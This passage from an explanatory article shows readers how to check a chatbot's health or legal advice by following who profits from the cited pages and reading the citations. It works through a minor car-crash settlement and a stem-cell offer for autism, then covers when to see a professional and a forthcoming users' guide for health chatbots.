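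The next check is who gets paid if the reader follows the advice. A booking form, a price list or a "free case review" button usually shows that the page's owner does. A page that sells something can still contain good advice, so the reader should direct their suspicion at the sentence that tells them to buy. This check fails when the financial interest is hidden, as with a patients' group that takes money from a manufacturer, or when a whole profession shares it. Goldman thought a bias shared by a whole profession was especially hard for novices to detect, because the other experts they would consult have it too.

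Opening the cited page can also reveal that it contradicts the chatbot's claim. In an example from DeVerna and colleagues, the cited article had debunked the gallstone diet it was cited to support. Readers can search the page for the key word and read the paragraphs around it. They should also check the page's date and, for legal advice, which place it covers. But a page can support the chatbot's claim and still be wrong, and even dermatologists gave up correct answers when a cited passage seemed to support a wrong one.

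### The minor crash, worked through

A driver in an American state with a dented car asks a chatbot, "Should I get a lawyer after a car accident?" On the invented figures used earlier, this plain wording makes "hire a lawyer" the more likely answer. She starts again, this time giving the date and the state. She says that there was only property damage, nobody was hurt, and the other driver's insurer has accepted liability. The insurer has offered $2,000, and the repair estimate is $2,300. She adds, "What would make a lawyer worth paying for here, and what haven't I told you?"

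Suppose the chatbot recommends a lawyer and links to two pages, both from injury law firms offering a free consultation. Together the pages are little better evidence than one, because both firms gain when readers hire a lawyer. The advice may still be right.

She can test the advice with arithmetic, without knowing any law. If a lawyer takes a share f of the payout, the payout has to rise by more than f/(1 − f) for the client to gain. For a fee of one third, that is 50%, so she would need a payout of more than $3,000 to beat the $2,000 offer. Even if a lawyer recovered all of the roughly $2,300 she is owed, she would keep about $1,533, which is less than the current offer.

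So she writes to the insurer, encloses the estimate and asks for the other $300. If the insurer refuses, she can complain to the state's insurance regulator or go to small claims court, both of which publish instructions for people without lawyers. She checks the time limit for suing on an official site rather than with the chatbot, because a mistake could make her lose the whole claim.

The answer depends on the facts staying the same. If her neck starts to hurt three days later, the insurer withdraws its admission, or the other car turns out to belong to the city, she should talk to a lawyer before signing a settlement, which normally gives up any further claim from the crash. If her neck hurts, she should also see a doctor. An injury firm's free consultation may be worthwhile at that point, but she should remember that the firm has a financial reason to tell her she needs its help.

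### Stem cells for autism, worked through

A father asks, "Can stem cells help my autistic son?" In the audit of questions like this one, sellers supplied almost a quarter of the links. He rewrites the question as "What did placebo-controlled trials of stem cells or cord blood for children with autism find, and what are the risks?" Clinics' pages seldom discuss such trials, so the new wording should steer the chatbot towards medical text.

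Asking again wouldn't expose a bias that the answers share, but he can learn more from the links. One page offers treatment packages and has testimonials from parents. If he searches for the clinic's name with "warning letter", he may find a letter from a regulator, though finding nothing proves little because regulators don't investigate every clinic.

He then looks for the trials. Researchers at Duke University first gave cord blood to 25 autistic children without a comparison group, and reported in 2017 that many had improved. A clinic could quote that result accurately, but it doesn't show that cord blood caused the improvement, because children develop over time and hopeful parents notice progress. In a later trial, Dawson, Sun and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 180 children aged two to seven to a single infusion of cord blood or a placebo. After six months, the children who received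 cord blood had not improved significantly more in social skills, the trial's main measure, than those who received the placebo.

The second trial should count for much more, because the placebo group shows how much the children would have seemed to improve anyway. He doesn't need to understand cell biology to see that. A sales page could still mislead him by mentioning only the signs of benefit that the 2020 trial found among children without an intellectual disability. When researchers examine many subgroups, some will seem to benefit by chance, so this finding is a reason to run another trial rather than to pay a clinic.

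He may also find that the clinic has listed a study on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's register. A listing doesn't mean the government has approved the treatment, and some clinics have registered studies that charge people to take part. The US Food and Drug Administration publishes a list of the cell therapies it has approved and what each is for, so he can check whether any are approved for autism.

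On this evidence, he should not buy the infusion. If he is still interested, he can ask his son's doctor about trials that have a comparison group and are free to join. The checks would be less useful to a father who trusts other parents' testimonials more than regulators and universities, because each one relied on a regulator or a university.

### When to stop and see a professional

Some situations require human help straight away. healthdirect tells people not to rely on AI for emergencies, diagnosis or treatment decisions, and to call an ambulance for severe symptoms, chest pain or difficulty breathing. Its advice on diagnosis is a little hard to follow exactly, because the first of its five sample prompts asks for possible causes of a list of symptoms. In law, the equivalent situations are a court summons, a criminal charge, an eviction notice, a threat of deportation and a document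 that gives up rights.

In other cases, whether to act on a chatbot's advice depends on how much harm a mistake could do and whether the user could undo it. Trying a different pillow for a sore neck is easy to reverse, but stopping a prescribed drug or missing a deadline may not be. A user should also stop relying on the chatbot when it keeps giving different answers in new conversations, or when the answer depends on a fact the user can't establish, such as whether a lump has changed.

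A chatbot can make an appointment more useful. One patient in Cao and colleagues' study, a woman with gum disease, used a chatbot to choose three questions for her dentist, about crown materials, chewing after surgery and discoloration. Dale also wants his patients to show him the chat, which lets the doctor correct the advice and see what the patient left out when asking for it.

*Building The Health Chatbot Users' Guide* (Khair, Kale and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Health* in February, announced a forthcoming, more detailed guide for the public. The University of Birmingham leads the work with experts from more than 20 institutions, and three members of the public serve as co-investigators, according to NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *World-first safety guide for public use of AI health chatbots* (2026). The team says it aims to reduce harm without discouraging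 use.

*Guidance for patient use of AI is in the works* (Digital Health Insights, 2026) reports that by March the team had identified a few "red lines": entering identifying information, using a chatbot in an emergency, and calculating doses. The team had also listed good uses, such as preparing questions for an appointment, and then planned to survey experts and release the guide later in 2026. However, the University of Birmingham's *The Health Chatbot Users’ Guide* lists the project as running until March 31, 2027, so the finished version may come later than planned. To find out whether the guide works, researchers would have to give it to some chatbot users and not others and compare their decisions, because expert agreement can't show that.

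In Britain it is also unclear who would teach people to use such a guide. Flashman thinks the National Health Service has no obvious mandate to do it, though he asks whether it should help anyway.

For people who can't afford a professional, free help is often easier to get for one narrow question than for a whole case. In Australia, healthdirect's nurses answer calls for free at any hour, and some other countries have similar lines. Pharmacists can usually check whether two drugs are safe together. In the United States, community health centres adjust their fees to income. Legal aid offices, university law clinics and court self-help centres advise people who qualify, and some lawyers will review a single document for a fixed fee. A chatbot can help find these services and turn a long story into a one-page summary with dates, which leaves more time for advice in a short appointment.

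If none of that is available, using a chatbot is probably better than doing nothing. In the test built from doctors' requests for specialist advice, even the worst system was better than doing nothing. The user can then choose the option that is easiest to reverse, take deadlines and doses only from official pages or the drug's leaflet, and ask in advance which signs would mean it is no longer safe to wait.
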